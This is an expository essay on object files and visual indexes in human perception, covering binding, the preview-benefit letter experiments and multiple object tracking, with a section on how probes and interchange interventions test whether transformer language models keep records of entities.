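# Object files in human vision and entity tracking in neural networks

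## Objects, features and what a file is

An object file is a short-lived record in the visual system that collects information about one object and stays with that object while it moves and changes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed such records in 1992 to explain how people see a moving, changing thing as one thing. Since about 1970, philosophers have similarly described thought in general as a filing system, with a mental file for each particular thing a person can think about (Goodman, 2024, *Mental Files*). Researchers have since looked in trained artificial neural networks for whatever keeps the facts about one object or person together and separate from the facts about others.

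### Which feature belongs to which thing

A system with detectors for red, blue, circle and square can detect every colour and shape in a picture of a red circle beside a blue square. But it cannot tell this picture from one of a blue circle beside a red square, because the same four detectors respond to both. The detectors don't register which colour belongs to which shape. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

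In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish features from objects using two lists of ones and zeros. The first, the feature code, has a one for every feature present somewhere in the scene, and the second, the object code, has a one for every combination of features that is present as an object. They define binding as specifying the object code.

| Scene | Feature code (red, blue, circle, square) | Object code (red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square) |
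|---|---|---|
| Red circle and blue square | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue circle and red square | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The object code determines the feature code, but not vice versa. Even in this small world, seven object codes have the feature code 1, 1, 1, 1: the two in the table, four for scenes with three objects, and one for the scene with all four.

People make binding errors too, which is a good reason to think that the brain first registers colours and shapes separately. Treisman describes the classic experiment in her memoir, the Society for Neuroscience's *Anne Treisman* (2014). She and Hilary Schmidt briefly flashed a card showing a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. People had to report the digits first, which kept their attention busy, and then any coloured letters they had seen. On about a third of the trials, they reported a letter in the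 colour of one of the other letters. Some of these reports could have been misreadings, so the experimenters subtracted the rate at which people named a colour or shape that was not on the card. After this correction, people had joined the features of two different objects on about a quarter of the trials. Treisman called these errors illusory conjunctions. She was convinced that people really saw them because about half the observers at some point reported coloured digits, although she had told them, correctly, that the digits would always be black.

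A patient known as RM had the same trouble all day long. He had damage to both parietal lobes, regions towards the top and back of the brain, and could not tell whether a spot was at the top or the bottom of a screen. Even when Treisman and her colleagues showed him just two coloured letters for several seconds, he often reported the wrong colour for a letter. He could find a red O among green Os and green Xs, where colour alone was enough to identify it, but not among green Os and red Xs, where he needed both colour and shape. RM found his own remedy: he looked at things through a tube, so that only one object's features reached him at a time.

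Treisman proposed that attention moves over the scene like a spotlight and joins the features it finds at each place. This would explain RM's errors, because RM could no longer tell where things were. Search times in healthy people also supported the theory. The time to find a red X among red Ts and green Xs rose steadily with the number of letters, while the time to find a blue letter, or an O, hardly rose at all. But Ken Nakayama and Jeremy Wolfe later found that in some displays, where colours and shapes were easier to tell apart, people picked out a combination just as fast however many items surrounded it. Treisman and Wolfe each amended the theory. It is therefore doubtful that binding always requires attending to items one at a time, though the binding errors themselves are well established.

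Another solution, which needs no spotlight of attention, is to build one detector for every combination of features, but the number of detectors multiplies with each kind of feature added. Eight colours and eight shapes need 64 detectors, adding eight sizes raises that to 512, and adding eight directions of motion raises it to 4,096. A red-circle detector also gives the same response to one red circle as to two, unless the system has a separate copy of it for each location. Huang and colleagues say a system has binding information if its internal state determines which objects are present, whether it uses combination detectors, object files or something else. By this definition, a system can solve the binding problem without having anything like an object file.

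### The same thing a moment later

Combination detectors have a worse problem when objects change. Suppose the red circle slides to the right and turns blue on the way. The red-circle detector stops responding and the blue-circle detector starts, just as they would if the red circle had vanished and a blue one had appeared. To see one circle changing colour, a system must treat the thing it sees now as the thing it saw a moment ago, which is the problem of persistence.

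Human vision tends strongly to identify an object over time by its position and movement before its appearance. Murez and Recanati (2016), in *Mental Files*, describe the tunnel effect, known to psychologists since the 1950s. A yellow ball moves behind a screen, and a red cup comes out the other side at about the time the ball should have. Viewers see one object that changed while hidden. They still see one object even when they judge that there were two, which suggests that the effect is perceptual and depends little on reasoning.

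*Let's Get Rid of the Concept of an Object File* (2023), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a display in which two pictures alternate on a screen. Each picture shows a bird and a rabbit, and the bird in one picture is closer to where the rabbit appears in the other than to where the bird does. At the right speed people see movement, and most see the bird glide across and turn into a rabbit, because that path is shorter. Block cites one estimate that path length has about 15 times as much influence as shape. Shape still has some influence, since people tend to see birds stay birds when the two paths are about equally long.

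Babies rely on position even more heavily. In an experiment that Murez and Recanati report, ten-month-olds watched a red ball come out from one side of a screen and then a blue ball from the other. Researchers could tell from what the infants looked at longest that they expected one ball, whereas an adult would conclude that there were two. Separate tests showed that infants of that age do notice the change of colour.

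The visual system can still mistake two objects for one, as when a conjuror swaps one coin for another and the audience sees a single coin throughout. *Object persistence in philosophy and psychology* (2007) therefore distinguishes what makes an object the same individual over time, which philosophers analyse, from the mechanisms that lead people to experience it as the same, which psychologists study. Object files are one proposed mechanism of this kind.

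### The three parts of a file

Block quotes a textbook definition of an object file as a visual representation that stays attached to a moving object, based on where and how it moves, and that stores and updates information about the object's appearance. Treisman compared it to a police file. When something happens, an officer opens a file labeled with the time and place, before anyone knows what the incident was, and adds details as they turn up.

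A woman looking out of a window at dusk might see something low and dark moving along the hedge and follow it with her eyes. When it comes out onto the lawn, she sees that it is brown and has four legs, and she takes it for the neighbour's dog. Then it turns under the lamp and she sees that it is a fox. Murez and Recanati divide mental files into three components, and the same division applies to what happens in her visual system and in her thinking.

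She keeps the same record from the hedge to the lamp, even though hardly any of its first contents survive. If a second fox just like the first came out of the hedge, she would need a separate record for it, even though the two records might contain exactly the same information for a while.

The record is also tied to its object, by a connection in the world rather than by its contents. For half a minute her record contained "the neighbour's dog", which was false of the animal on the lawn and true of another animal asleep next door. The record was still about the fox, because her eyes were following it.

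And there is the information: low, dark, moving left, then brown, then dog, then fox with "dog" struck out.

These can go wrong separately, which is the main reason to distinguish them. The information may be false while the tie holds, as it was with the dog. The tie may shift to a different animal, as when the fox goes behind the shed, a cat comes out, and she keeps adding to the same record. Or the record may be lost, as when the telephone rings, she looks away, and she then starts again with "some animal", although the fox has not moved.

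Treisman and Kanwisher (1998), in *Perceiving visually presented objects*, distinguish representing an object as the viewer currently sees it from the further step of recognising its type, for instance as a banana. A person can have a file on an unfamiliar gadget without knowing what type of thing it is, and can think about bananas in general without having a file on any particular banana. A review that Treisman and Kanwisher cite suggests that people carry only about four visual files across an eye movement. The best-known evidence for such files is that people name a letter slightly faster when it reappears in the same moving object.

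Block would drop the term "object file" because he thinks psychologists use it for two fundamentally different things. One is a picture-like representation in perception. The other is a partly conceptual representation in working memory, the store that holds a few items ready for use. This second kind often distorts the perceptual material to suit the task. In philosophy, Goodman finds that supporters of mental files still disagree about how seriously to take the comparison with a filing system. Both complaints are fair, and they are a reason to ask which of the three parts a given system has before arguing about the word.

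### Looking inside a neural network

Psychologists have to infer mental records of objects from people's errors and reaction times. A researcher can read every number inside an artificial neural network, but none of the numbers is labeled with what it represents.

A neural network represents its input as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the ones it receives. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector. Most current language models are transformers, which keep one running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer computes a new vector from it and adds the result back in. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but as a small example, if the vector is (3, 0, 0) and a layer adds (0, 2, 0), it becomes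 (3, 2, 0). The 3 is still there for later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

Part of each layer processes each position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions and is of most interest to anyone looking for files. From each running vector, the network computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the receiving position's query with each available position's key, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it brings over. In most language models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

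Suppose the text is "The circle is red and the square is blue. The circle is", and the model has to supply the next word. Leave out all the words except the two colours, and suppose that in the keys and the query the first number stands for the circle and the second for the square. The query at the end of the text is (2, 0). The weight on each position is

weight = exp(query · key) / sum of exp(query · key) over all positions,

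where the dot means: multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results.

| Position | Key | Value | Query · key | exp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| "blue" | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |

The network then mixes the values in those proportions: 0.88 × (10, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 10) = (8.8, 1.2). If the first number of a value stands for red and the second for blue, the result is mostly red. The network adds this result to the running vector at the end of the text, and later layers turn the sum into the word "red". Real networks follow the same steps, except that they scale down the query-key products before taking the exponential. A larger query of (4, 0) would have increased the weight on "red" to 0.98.

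The example cheats in one place. It works only because the key at "red" already marks the circle, and the word "red" has nothing circular about it. Some earlier layer must have brought that information over from the word "circle". Attention of this kind can fetch a colour once something has linked it to its shape, so the binding problem has only moved back a step, to the question of what the link consists of in a trained model. (It also has little beyond the name in common with Treisman's attention. Hers is a spotlight on one place at a time, while a transformer computes these weights for many positions at once.)

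### Information that is present and information that is used

To find out what an unlabelled vector contains, researchers often train a linear probe on it. They run the network on many texts and save the vector at a chosen layer and position each time. The circle is red in some texts and blue in others. The probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts "red" if the total is above zero. If the trained probe predicts well on new texts, the vectors contain the circle's colour in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Failure is weaker evidence that the colour is absent, because the vectors may contain it in another form. For example, Huang and colleagues recovered far more binding information from one image model's summary vector with a probe that multiplies pairs of entries than with a linear probe.

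Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information the probe decodes. Suppose one entry in the running vector grew with the length of the sentence, and every later layer multiplied that entry by zero. A probe could read off the length perfectly, but the length would have no effect on anything the network did. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measurements, noting that the network may have no access to what an observer can decode with a probe.

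To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs and replace an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from the other. Suppose the second text is "The square is red and the circle is blue. The circle is". The colour words are in the same positions as in the first text, but the key at "red" is now (0, 1) and the key at "blue" is (1, 0). The researchers run the first text again with these two keys in place of its own and change nothing else. The query (2, 0) now matches the key at "blue", the weights swap, and the mixture becomes (1.2, 8.8). The model answers "blue" even though the circle in the first text is red, which shows that it uses the keys to find the colour. If the researchers had swapped the entry for sentence length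 instead, the answer would have stayed "red".

Interventions can also mislead. If a swap changes nothing, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. If the swap does change the answer, any difference between the two vectors could be the cause, so researchers pick pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. A vector from one run, inserted into another, can also put the network into a state that no real text would produce. Even so, an answer that changes in the predicted direction over many pairs of inputs is much better evidence that the network uses the information than any probe can give.

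Passing both kinds of test for "red circle" is still not evidence of a file, because a network with a detector for every combination would pass them too. A file must also remain the same record while its contents change, and something other than those contents must tie it to its object. Does any network trained on images or text have records like that? Does any have one for itself, as a person seems to when she thinks "I"?

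## Letters in moving boxes: the experiments behind object files

Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992), in *The reviewing of object files*, tested the idea of object files by timing people as they read single letters aloud. In their best-known design, each trial starts with two empty frames on the screen, one above and one below a small cross that the viewer keeps her eyes on. A letter briefly appears in each frame, say an A in the top and a B in the bottom. The letters disappear and the empty frames slide, the top one to the right of the cross and the bottom one to the left. Then a single letter appears in one of the frames, with bars above and below it so that she can find it quickly, and she names it as fast as she can.

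That letter may be an A in the right frame, which held the A before, an A in the left frame, which held the B, or a letter she has not just seen, such as a C. In every case she could name it without having noticed the first two letters, so any effect they have on her speed comes from something her visual system does automatically.

The naming times in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, though they are of a realistic size.

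| Condition | Letter | Frame it appears in | Naming time (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object | A | The one that held the A | 610 milliseconds |
| Different object | A | The one that held the B | 640 milliseconds |
| New letter | C | Either | 655 milliseconds |

Seeing an A makes any A easier to name a moment later, wherever it turns up, probably because the viewer's long-term knowledge of that letter is still active. The saving is the general priming:

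general priming = new letter − different object = 655 − 640 = 15 milliseconds.

General priming can't explain why she is faster still when the A comes back in its own frame, because she has seen an A equally recently in both conditions. This extra saving is the object-specific preview benefit:

object-specific preview benefit = different object − same object = 640 − 610 = 30 milliseconds.

An experimenter who compared only the same-object and new-letter trials would get 45 milliseconds and run the two effects together.

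Part of the benefit may be a delay on the different-object trials. When the A appears in the frame that held the B, the record for that frame has the wrong letter, and correcting the record may take time. The subtraction can't separate a saving in one condition from a delay in the other, but either would mean that the visual system had kept the B on record for that frame in particular.

### Why the frames have to move

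If the frames stayed still, memory for places would be a much simpler explanation for the faster naming than records of objects. The viewer might remember that there was an A at the top of the screen and be quicker to name another A there.

When the frames move, the final letter appears somewhere no letter has been. The viewer also can't link it to the nearest earlier position, because each finishing position is equally far from both starting positions. For example, if the frames start 3 centimetres above and below the cross and finish 4 centimetres to either side of it, all of these distances are 5 centimetres. Only the movement of a frame, which is empty as it travels, connects the position on the right with the top of the screen rather than the bottom. Kahneman and colleagues got the same results with triangular frames as with square ones.

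However, memory for places remains when objects move. Hollingworth and Rasmussen (2010), in *Binding objects to locations*, tested people's memory for the colours of objects that had changed position. Their memory for the colours moved with the objects, as object files predict, but they also still associated the colours with the original places, even though they had seen the objects move. A viewer seems to keep both a record that travels with each object and a record of the scene's original layout, so an experiment with static objects can't show which of them she is using.

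The moving condition is therefore the important one, but Sasi, Friedman and Lamy write in *The go no-go reviewing paradigm* that replicating the preview benefit "has proved difficult". They offer a changed version of the task as a more reliable measure. Each time the eyes jump, the image of every object sweeps very fast across the retina. In *Maintaining object files at saccadic speeds*, Ince, Hübner and Rolfs tested whether object files could keep up with such fast movement. They showed digits inside two striped patches while people held their eyes still. The patches then stayed put, moved slowly, moved at the speed of an eye movement, or jumped to a new position.

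When the patches had not moved, people responded faster to a digit they had already seen in the same patch. They showed no significant benefit when the patches moved, even slowly. This is some evidence against the theory, because a benefit only for static objects is what a memory for places would produce. But Ince and colleagues present these as first results from an unfinished study, in which a real effect of a few hundredths of a second could easily fail to reach significance. Their static benefit also came from a comparison with new digits, so it may include general priming. I don't think these results show that the preview benefit is a mistake, but they are a reason not to treat it as a large effect that every experiment will find.

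### Finding the file, reading it and joining the two views

Kahneman and colleagues explain the benefit by three operations that take place when the final letter appears. The first, correspondence, determines which earlier object, if any, the current one continues, based on where the objects were and how they moved. The second, reviewing, retrieves the information stored in that earlier object's file. The third, impletion (from a Latin word for filling up), combines the retrieved information with what is on the screen now, so that the viewer sees one thing that moved or changed.

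In the example, correspondence links the frame on the right to the frame that began at the top. Reviewing retrieves the A from that frame's file, and the viewer names the new A sooner because it matches the stored one. If a B appears there instead, the file still belongs to the frame but its contents are out of date, and the viewer sees the same frame with a changed letter.

The order of the first two operations is essential, because the preview benefit exists only if something other than the letter selects the file. If the visual system ignored the movement and searched its files for a matching letter, an A on the left would retrieve the A from the top frame's file as easily as an A on the right would, and the two conditions would take the same time.

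According to the summary of the theory in *Perceived Object Continuity and Spontaneous Retrieval of Features from an Inhibited Object*, attending to an object is enough to start the reviewing. The preview benefit might then be larger when people know in advance where to attend. In their fourth study, Kahneman and colleagues marked the position of the final letter either before it appeared or at the same moment, and the early marker gave a larger benefit. Their fifth study did not support the prediction. The fourth study had also used different people for the early and late markers, so the original paper left the role of attention uncertain.

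Treisman's report on her research in 1990 and 1991 describes a search task that showed a similar division between finding a record and using its contents. People looked for particular coloured letters in a ring of other letters. When the same target appeared in the same place on two trials running, they found it about 15 per cent faster the second time. The speedup roughly halved, and was no longer statistically reliable, when the target appeared in a different place. People found a different target in the same place no faster, and perhaps slightly more slowly. Treisman suggested that the place retrieves the earlier record, whose contents then help if they match the new target and hinder if they don't. Nothing moved in these displays, so place could link a target to the earlier record, as the frame's path does in the letter experiments.

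### What goes into a file

The letter experiments show that an object file can hold information about an A, but not whether that information is the letter's shape or its identity. In *What's in an object file?*, Gordon and Irwin (1996) found that the object-specific benefit survived when the letters of a word changed between capitals and lower case, even though "BREAD" and "bread" look quite different. Reading one word also makes a related word easier to recognise, as "doctor" does for "nurse", but this effect did not depend on the two words appearing in the same object. The file apparently held the word's identity but not its wider associations in long-term memory. Gordon and Irwin (2000) later found an object-specific benefit even between a picture and the word for the thing it showed.

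Files can't consist only of such identities, though, because people also see things they have no name for. In the same report, Treisman describes experiments with meaningless shapes. People saw a green shape overlapping a red one and judged whether the green one matched a white shape to the right. If the red shape they had just ignored became the green shape on the next trial, they answered more slowly than usual. This happened even if they had never seen the shape before the trial on which they ignored it. They must have formed some record of it in a single glance, with no stored description to match it to.

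### What keeps a file open

The tunnel effect, in which a ball seems to turn into a cup behind a screen, is hard to measure from people's reports because they might be describing what they think the experimenter has in mind. To avoid this problem, Flombaum and Scholl (2006), in *A temporal same-object advantage in the tunnel effect*, had people watch several objects move back and forth behind screens and report when one changed colour. People noticed more of the changes when the timing and path made the object seem to be the same one throughout than when there was a gap in its movement.

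Object files explain this result, which may seem odd because one might expect a change to stand out more when a new object seems to have arrived. To notice a change of colour, a viewer has to compare the new colour with the old one. The old colour is available for comparison if the movement leads back to the old file, but the visual system is less likely to consult that file if it has opened a new one.

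Infants also give an object's path priority over its appearance. Spelke and colleagues (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, showed four-month-olds an object moving behind one screen and an identical-looking object coming out from behind a second screen. Nothing appeared in the gap between the screens, so a single object could not have made the trip. The infants expected two objects, although they had only ever seen one at a time.

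In the opposite case, the objects look different but move in a way that could be the movement of a single object, as with the red and blue balls that ten-month-olds took for one ball. The psychologists Susan Carey and Fei Xu found that infants also took two different toys for one, unless they had first seen both at the same time for a few seconds. By twelve months, infants expected two toys without that help. In *Infants' knowledge of objects* (2001), Carey and Xu argue that young infants track objects with the same object files that adults use in vision, and that a second system, which counts objects by their kind, develops towards the end of the first year.

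The age at which infants use appearance depends heavily on the test. Using simpler events, Wilcox (1999) found in *Object individuation* that infants used differences in shape and size at four and a half months, in pattern at seven and a half, and in colour at eleven and a half. Ten-month-olds already notice a change of colour, so the later development is in using colour to decide how many objects there are.

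### When appearance decides

Researchers have disagreed about adults in much the same way. Mitroff and Alvarez (2007) reported six experiments in *Space and time, not surface features, guide object persistence*. Position over time readily determined which object showed the preview benefit, while colour and shape did not. Moore, Stephens and Hein (2010) countered with *Features, as well as space and time, guide object persistence*.

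Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how good the evidence of movement is. When a frame moves across the display in full view, people can identify it by its path, so its colour adds little. They can't see that path while the frame is hidden behind another object. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009), in *Object correspondence across brief occlusion is established on the basis of both spatiotemporal and surface feature cues*, hid objects briefly and found that a consistent colour and a consistent path both strongly influenced which object people took for which. The visual system probably uses whatever evidence is available, and movement usually provides better evidence.

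Balaban (2026), in *Working memory's pointer system is governed by physical objecthood, not spatiotemporal information*, goes further and argues that even movement matters only because it helps determine what counts as an object. The experiments concern the pointers that connect records in working memory to things in view, an idea with roots in Pylyshyn's visual indexes. If a pointer fails, working memory has to discard the record and start a new one, and people briefly miss changes in the thing they are watching. Balaban used those missed changes as a sign that a pointer had failed.

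In the first experiment, 15 people watched a black polygon drift across the screen for a second and said whether one half of it had changed shape on the way. Sometimes the polygon made a right-angled turn at the midpoint. People noticed the shape changes just as often when it turned as when it didn't, even if the change came at the moment of turning.

In the second experiment, with 30 people, only half of the polygon turned, so it broke in two. People now missed many of the changes made at the moment of the split. They missed more even in the half that kept moving straight. If a pointer followed only a path, it could have stayed with that half. Balaban concludes that the pointer belonged to the whole polygon and failed when the polygon ceased to exist.

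The split caused a smaller drop in performance when one half was black and the other blue from the start, presumably because people already had a pointer to each half. In earlier work that Balaban describes, a thin black frame around each half of a square had a similar effect. Colour and outline can thus determine how many objects there are to follow, even if people then follow them mainly by their movement.

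The first experiment is weaker evidence for this view than the second, because a polygon that turns a corner still moves along an unbroken path, and defenders of the priority of movement can say that this is all a file needs. Balaban accepts that an unbroken path is necessary for something to be one physical object. The split polygon is harder for those defenders to explain, because one half followed an unbroken path and the pointer still failed. Balaban also cites a study of brain activity in which people watched objects pass behind a screen. When an object failed to reappear, the signal showed working memory starting afresh. The signal showed no such restart if people had first seen a hole behind the screen that the object could have fallen into, although the visible movements were identical. These tasks measure working memory and don't involve naming letters, so the results may not carry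 over to everything psychologists have called an object file.

### Picture or list

Philosophers who use object files as a model for files in thought want to know what form the information in a file takes. *Intelligent action guidance and the use of mixed representational formats* sets out two principles by which the philosophers E. J. Green and Jake Quilty-Dunn define a picture-like (iconic) representation. Each part of the representation stands for a part of the scene, and each part represents several properties at once. In a photograph of a red cup, the patch that shows the handle shows its colour, shape and position together. The photograph has no separate piece for "red" that could be removed without also removing the shape.

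The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrates the contrast with a cup of coffee. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" gives no information about how much coffee there is, how dark it is or how big the cup is, but a photograph that shows the coffee almost inevitably shows all three.

Santiago Echeverri (2017), in *Visual Reference and Iconic Content*, takes object files to be icons of the objects they represent. Green and Quilty-Dunn, in *What Is an Object File?*, argue instead that a file stores features such as colour, shape and orientation separately, each with its own symbol.

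The results on changed capitals favour the idea that an object file is like a form with separate entries rather than a snapshot. A snapshot of "bread" is a poor match for "BREAD", whereas an entry recording which word it was would match exactly. Evidence from forgetting also supports the form. In *Object features fail independently in visual working memory*, Fougnie and Alvarez (2011) asked people to remember coloured objects at various angles and then report both the colour and the angle of one of them. People who had completely forgotten one feature often still remembered the other, which is easier to explain if colour and angle are stored separately than if a single picture carries both. Such losses aren't evidence against object files, since a file could lose one entry and still represent the same object.

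A defender of the picture account can reply that these experiments test what people retain after the objects have gone. Block distinguishes a picture-like record in perception from a partly conceptual one in working memory, so both sides could be right about different records. The letter task doesn't settle the matter, because the viewer has to name the letter, and a visual system that kept a perfect picture of the A might still prepare its name and attach it to the moving frame. Evidence that people can lose an object's colour but keep its shape while the object is still in plain view would be much harder to reconcile with the picture account.

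## Tracking several identical objects: Pylyshyn's visual indexes

The letter experiments show that information can travel with an object, but they don't explain how the visual system follows the object. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, studied this ability on its own, using objects that all looked the same.

A viewer sees ten white crosses standing still on a black screen. Between one and five of them flash for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then all ten move about at random while she keeps her eyes on a small square in the middle. Some seconds later, a solid white square replaces one of the crosses for less than a tenth of a second, and she has to press a key only if that cross was a target. In some later versions, the crosses stop and she picks out all the targets with a mouse.

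Seven students took part. With five targets, they responded to 85.6 per cent of the flashes on targets, though the weakest student missed 28 per cent. They responded to only 4.9 per cent of the flashes on other crosses, so they weren't just pressing the key whenever something flashed.

A viewer can't do this task by remembering what the targets look like, because all the crosses look the same. If a target starts near the top left corner, a different cross may be there a second later. Even comparing photographs of the screen at the start and at the final flash wouldn't show her which crosses are targets, because that depends on the path each cross took in between.

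### A spotlight with a list of places

She might still track the targets by description if she kept updating the descriptions. She could attend to each target in turn and note its location. She could then return to the first location on the list, take the nearest cross to be the target, note its new location, and keep cycling through the list. This method needs only one focus of attention and a short list.

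Pylyshyn and Storm designed their second experiment to defeat it. Eight crosses, four of them targets, moved at an average of 7.6 degrees of visual angle per second. (A little finger at arm's length covers about one degree.) The crosses changed speed and direction every 100 to 150 milliseconds, and each target always had another cross within 1.5 degrees of it. The shortest route round the four targets averaged 34 degrees, which helps in calculating how far a cross travels during one round.

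| Speed of attention | Time for one round | Distance a cross moves meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds per degree, the fastest published estimate | 136 milliseconds | 1.0 degree |
| 20 milliseconds per degree, a middling estimate | 680 milliseconds | 5.2 degrees |

Even with the fastest spotlight, the wrong cross would often be nearest to a target's stored location by the time the spotlight returned. Pylyshyn and Storm simulated the method on the movements they had shown in their experiment. At 4 milliseconds per degree, it succeeded less than 8 per cent of the time, or less than 20 per cent if it also predicted where each target was heading. Allowing for lucky guesses raised the limit to about 40 per cent. The eleven students in the experiment correctly identified 87.1 per cent of the flashes on targets.

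The calculation assumes that attention has to cross the space between one target and the next. Some later estimates suggest that attention can switch between objects in as little as 33 milliseconds. If there were two spotlights, each covering two targets, each could return to the same target every 66 milliseconds. A cross moved only half a degree in that time, and the crosses always stayed at least 0.75 degrees apart. The experiment is therefore good evidence against one sweeping spotlight, but not against every explanation that relies on attention. Pylyshyn later acknowledged that he couldn't exclude four separate beams of attention, one on each target.

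### How an index works

Pylyshyn's own explanation came from work on a computer program. He recalls in *Perception, Representation and the World* that in the 1970s he and his colleagues were building a model of geometrical reasoning that would draw a diagram and detect its features as it went. When the program found a right angle, it could not tell whether this was the corner of a triangle it had already drawn, because it might have described that corner differently before. The team wanted something like a finger that they could leave on the corner. Pylyshyn called these fingers FINSTs, short for "fingers of instantiation", and later also visual indexes.

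*Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (Pylyshyn, 2001) describes how visual indexes would work in human vision. Early visual processes divide the scene into clusters of features, most of which correspond to physical objects. A cluster that suddenly appears or flashes gets one of four or five indexes before the viewer has recognised what it is. The index then stays with that cluster as it moves and changes. While the index is attached, the viewer can use it to look at the object, reach for it or check whether it is red. Whatever the viewer finds out is added to the record connected to that index.

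A visual index is similar to a pointer in a computer program. A pointer holds the address of a stored item but no information about the item itself, so the program can follow it and read whatever is there now. Unlike the fixed address in memory, an index has to move with its object.

Pylyshyn sketches a simple network that could keep an index on a moving object without using a description of it. In this network, each object produces a peak of activity on a map of the scene. The highest peak captures an index, and the network slightly raises the activity immediately around that peak. When the object moves a little, its peak moves into the area of raised activity and remains the highest, so the index moves with it. The object's brightness and position cause the index to attach and move, but the network doesn't use a record of either property.

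Indexes should also help people find things. In an experiment that Pylyshyn describes, he and Jacquie Burkell showed people 11 black Xs and, a second later, added three to five more. A tenth of a second after that, all the Xs turned into slanted red or green lines, and people searched for one line of a particular colour and slant. Their search time depended only on the lines that had replaced the late Xs. The distance between those lines made no difference, which makes sense if people can go straight to an indexed object. Watson and Humphreys independently found much the same thing, but explained it by suppression of the older items. Pylyshyn replies that suppression might be how the visual system implements its indexes. That may be true, but then the search results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

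In another series of experiments, Brian Scholl and Pylyshyn tested what happens when a target disappears for a moment. People kept track of objects that vanished bit by bit along a fixed edge and reappeared in the same way, as if they had passed behind something. They did much worse when the objects shrank to a point and then grew again, although these objects were out of sight at the same places and times. An index can apparently persist while its target is out of sight if something seems to have blocked the view. As in Balaban's experiment with the polygon that split in two, what counts as one object matters as well as where it is.

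### What an index adds to an object file

Kahneman and colleagues suggested that an index "might be the initial phase of a simple object file", and Pylyshyn agrees. The index ties a record to its object. A viewer can have an index on something before she has recorded anything about it, but without an index she may be unable to tell which of several similar objects a record describes.

Pylyshyn also holds that the file's contents do not help keep the index attached. Kahneman and colleagues likewise held that matching does not use the letters, but Pylyshyn denies that tracking uses even a stored position.

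People do seem to get some help from the contents of object files. Later experiments found that distinct colours make moving targets easier to follow. Pylyshyn thinks that people store the targets' positions relative to one another and use them to recover when an index loses its target. Someone who loses a target and finds it again because she remembers it was the green one has used her file on it. Pylyshyn could say that she was repairing her tracking rather than tracking, but an experiment that counts only correct answers at the end can't easily distinguish the two.

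### Keeping the targets but losing which is which

If each target has its own index, a viewer should be able to attach different information to each. Pylyshyn tested this in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004) by giving each target its own identifier at the start, such as a number or a location. People were poor at recalling these identifiers afterwards, even for targets they had tracked successfully.

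Part of the explanation may be that the usual score does not count one type of mistake. Suppose targets 1 and 2 pass close together and their indexes swap. Both indexes are still on targets, so the viewer picks out the right crosses and gets a perfect tracking score, but she gives each target the other's number. If an index instead moves to a cross that was never a target, she loses both the target and its number, and her score drops.

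A simple mix-up over positions can't be the whole explanation, though, because it should affect all pairs of nearby objects equally. Observers were more likely to confuse two targets that came close together than a target and a nontarget that did. The visual system may suppress the nontargets, which would make it harder for an index to jump to one of them.

This finding challenges the idea that an object file carries an object's identity. The indexes may have swapped targets and taken their files with them, so that the file marked "3" is now attached to the wrong cross. Or each index may have stayed on its target, but the viewer didn't store the number securely in the file. The viewer may also have tracked the targets as a group, without a separate file for each. People do better when the targets look different from one another throughout, but they still lose track of some identities, so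 weak memory for the numbers is probably only part of the problem.

To answer "Was this a target?", a viewer has to know that the cross in front of her was one of the crosses that flashed, but not which one. This is slightly less than Pylyshyn had argued the task logically requires, which is following each target as an individual. In the letter experiments, by contrast, a letter stayed with its own frame, but there were only two frames, and people never had to report which letter had been where.

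### Four fingers or a shared supply

A person with exactly four indexes should track up to four targets about equally well and begin to fail at five. With five targets, 80 per cent of the target flashes would fall on a cross with an index. If she guessed right on half of the rest, she would score 90 per cent. The students' score of 85.6 per cent is compatible with a limit of four indexes.

It is harder to explain why errors gradually became more frequent and responses slower as the number of targets increased. Pylyshyn and Storm accepted that a purely parallel process would produce this pattern only if the targets shared a limited resource, so that each extra target left the visual system with less precise information about the others.

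Later research has strengthened the case for something like a shared resource. People can track fewer objects when the objects move fast or come close together, and in some experiments they have tracked as many as eight slow ones. The index theory can explain the failures at high speed, since an index might lose a fast object, but a theory with only four or five indexes has more trouble explaining how people track eight objects. Some psychologists have proposed that there is no limit on the number of trackers. In their account, each tracked object has its own peak of activity, which suppresses activity nearby, and people lose a target when two objects get too close. This is much like Pylyshyn's own sketch of a moving peak, but without the fixed supply of indexes.

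Tracking could also be a matter of working out the likeliest path from uncertain positions. Imagine two identical crosses on a line, a target last seen at 0 centimetres and a nontarget at 4. A moment later there are crosses at 1 and 3. Either both crosses moved 1 centimetre, or they passed each other and both moved 3. If the movements follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of s centimetres, and neither possibility was likelier to begin with, the odds in favour of the short movements are

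odds = exp((3² + 3² − 1² − 1²) / 2s²) = exp(8 / s²).

When s is 2, the odds are 7.4 to 1, so there is an 88 per cent chance that the target is now at 1. When the crosses are faster and s is 4, the odds fall to 1.65 to 1 and the chance to 62 per cent. A system that worked this way would make more mistakes with fast or crowded objects, and it would have more chances to make a mistake when tracking more targets. It could have these limits without a fixed number of pointers.

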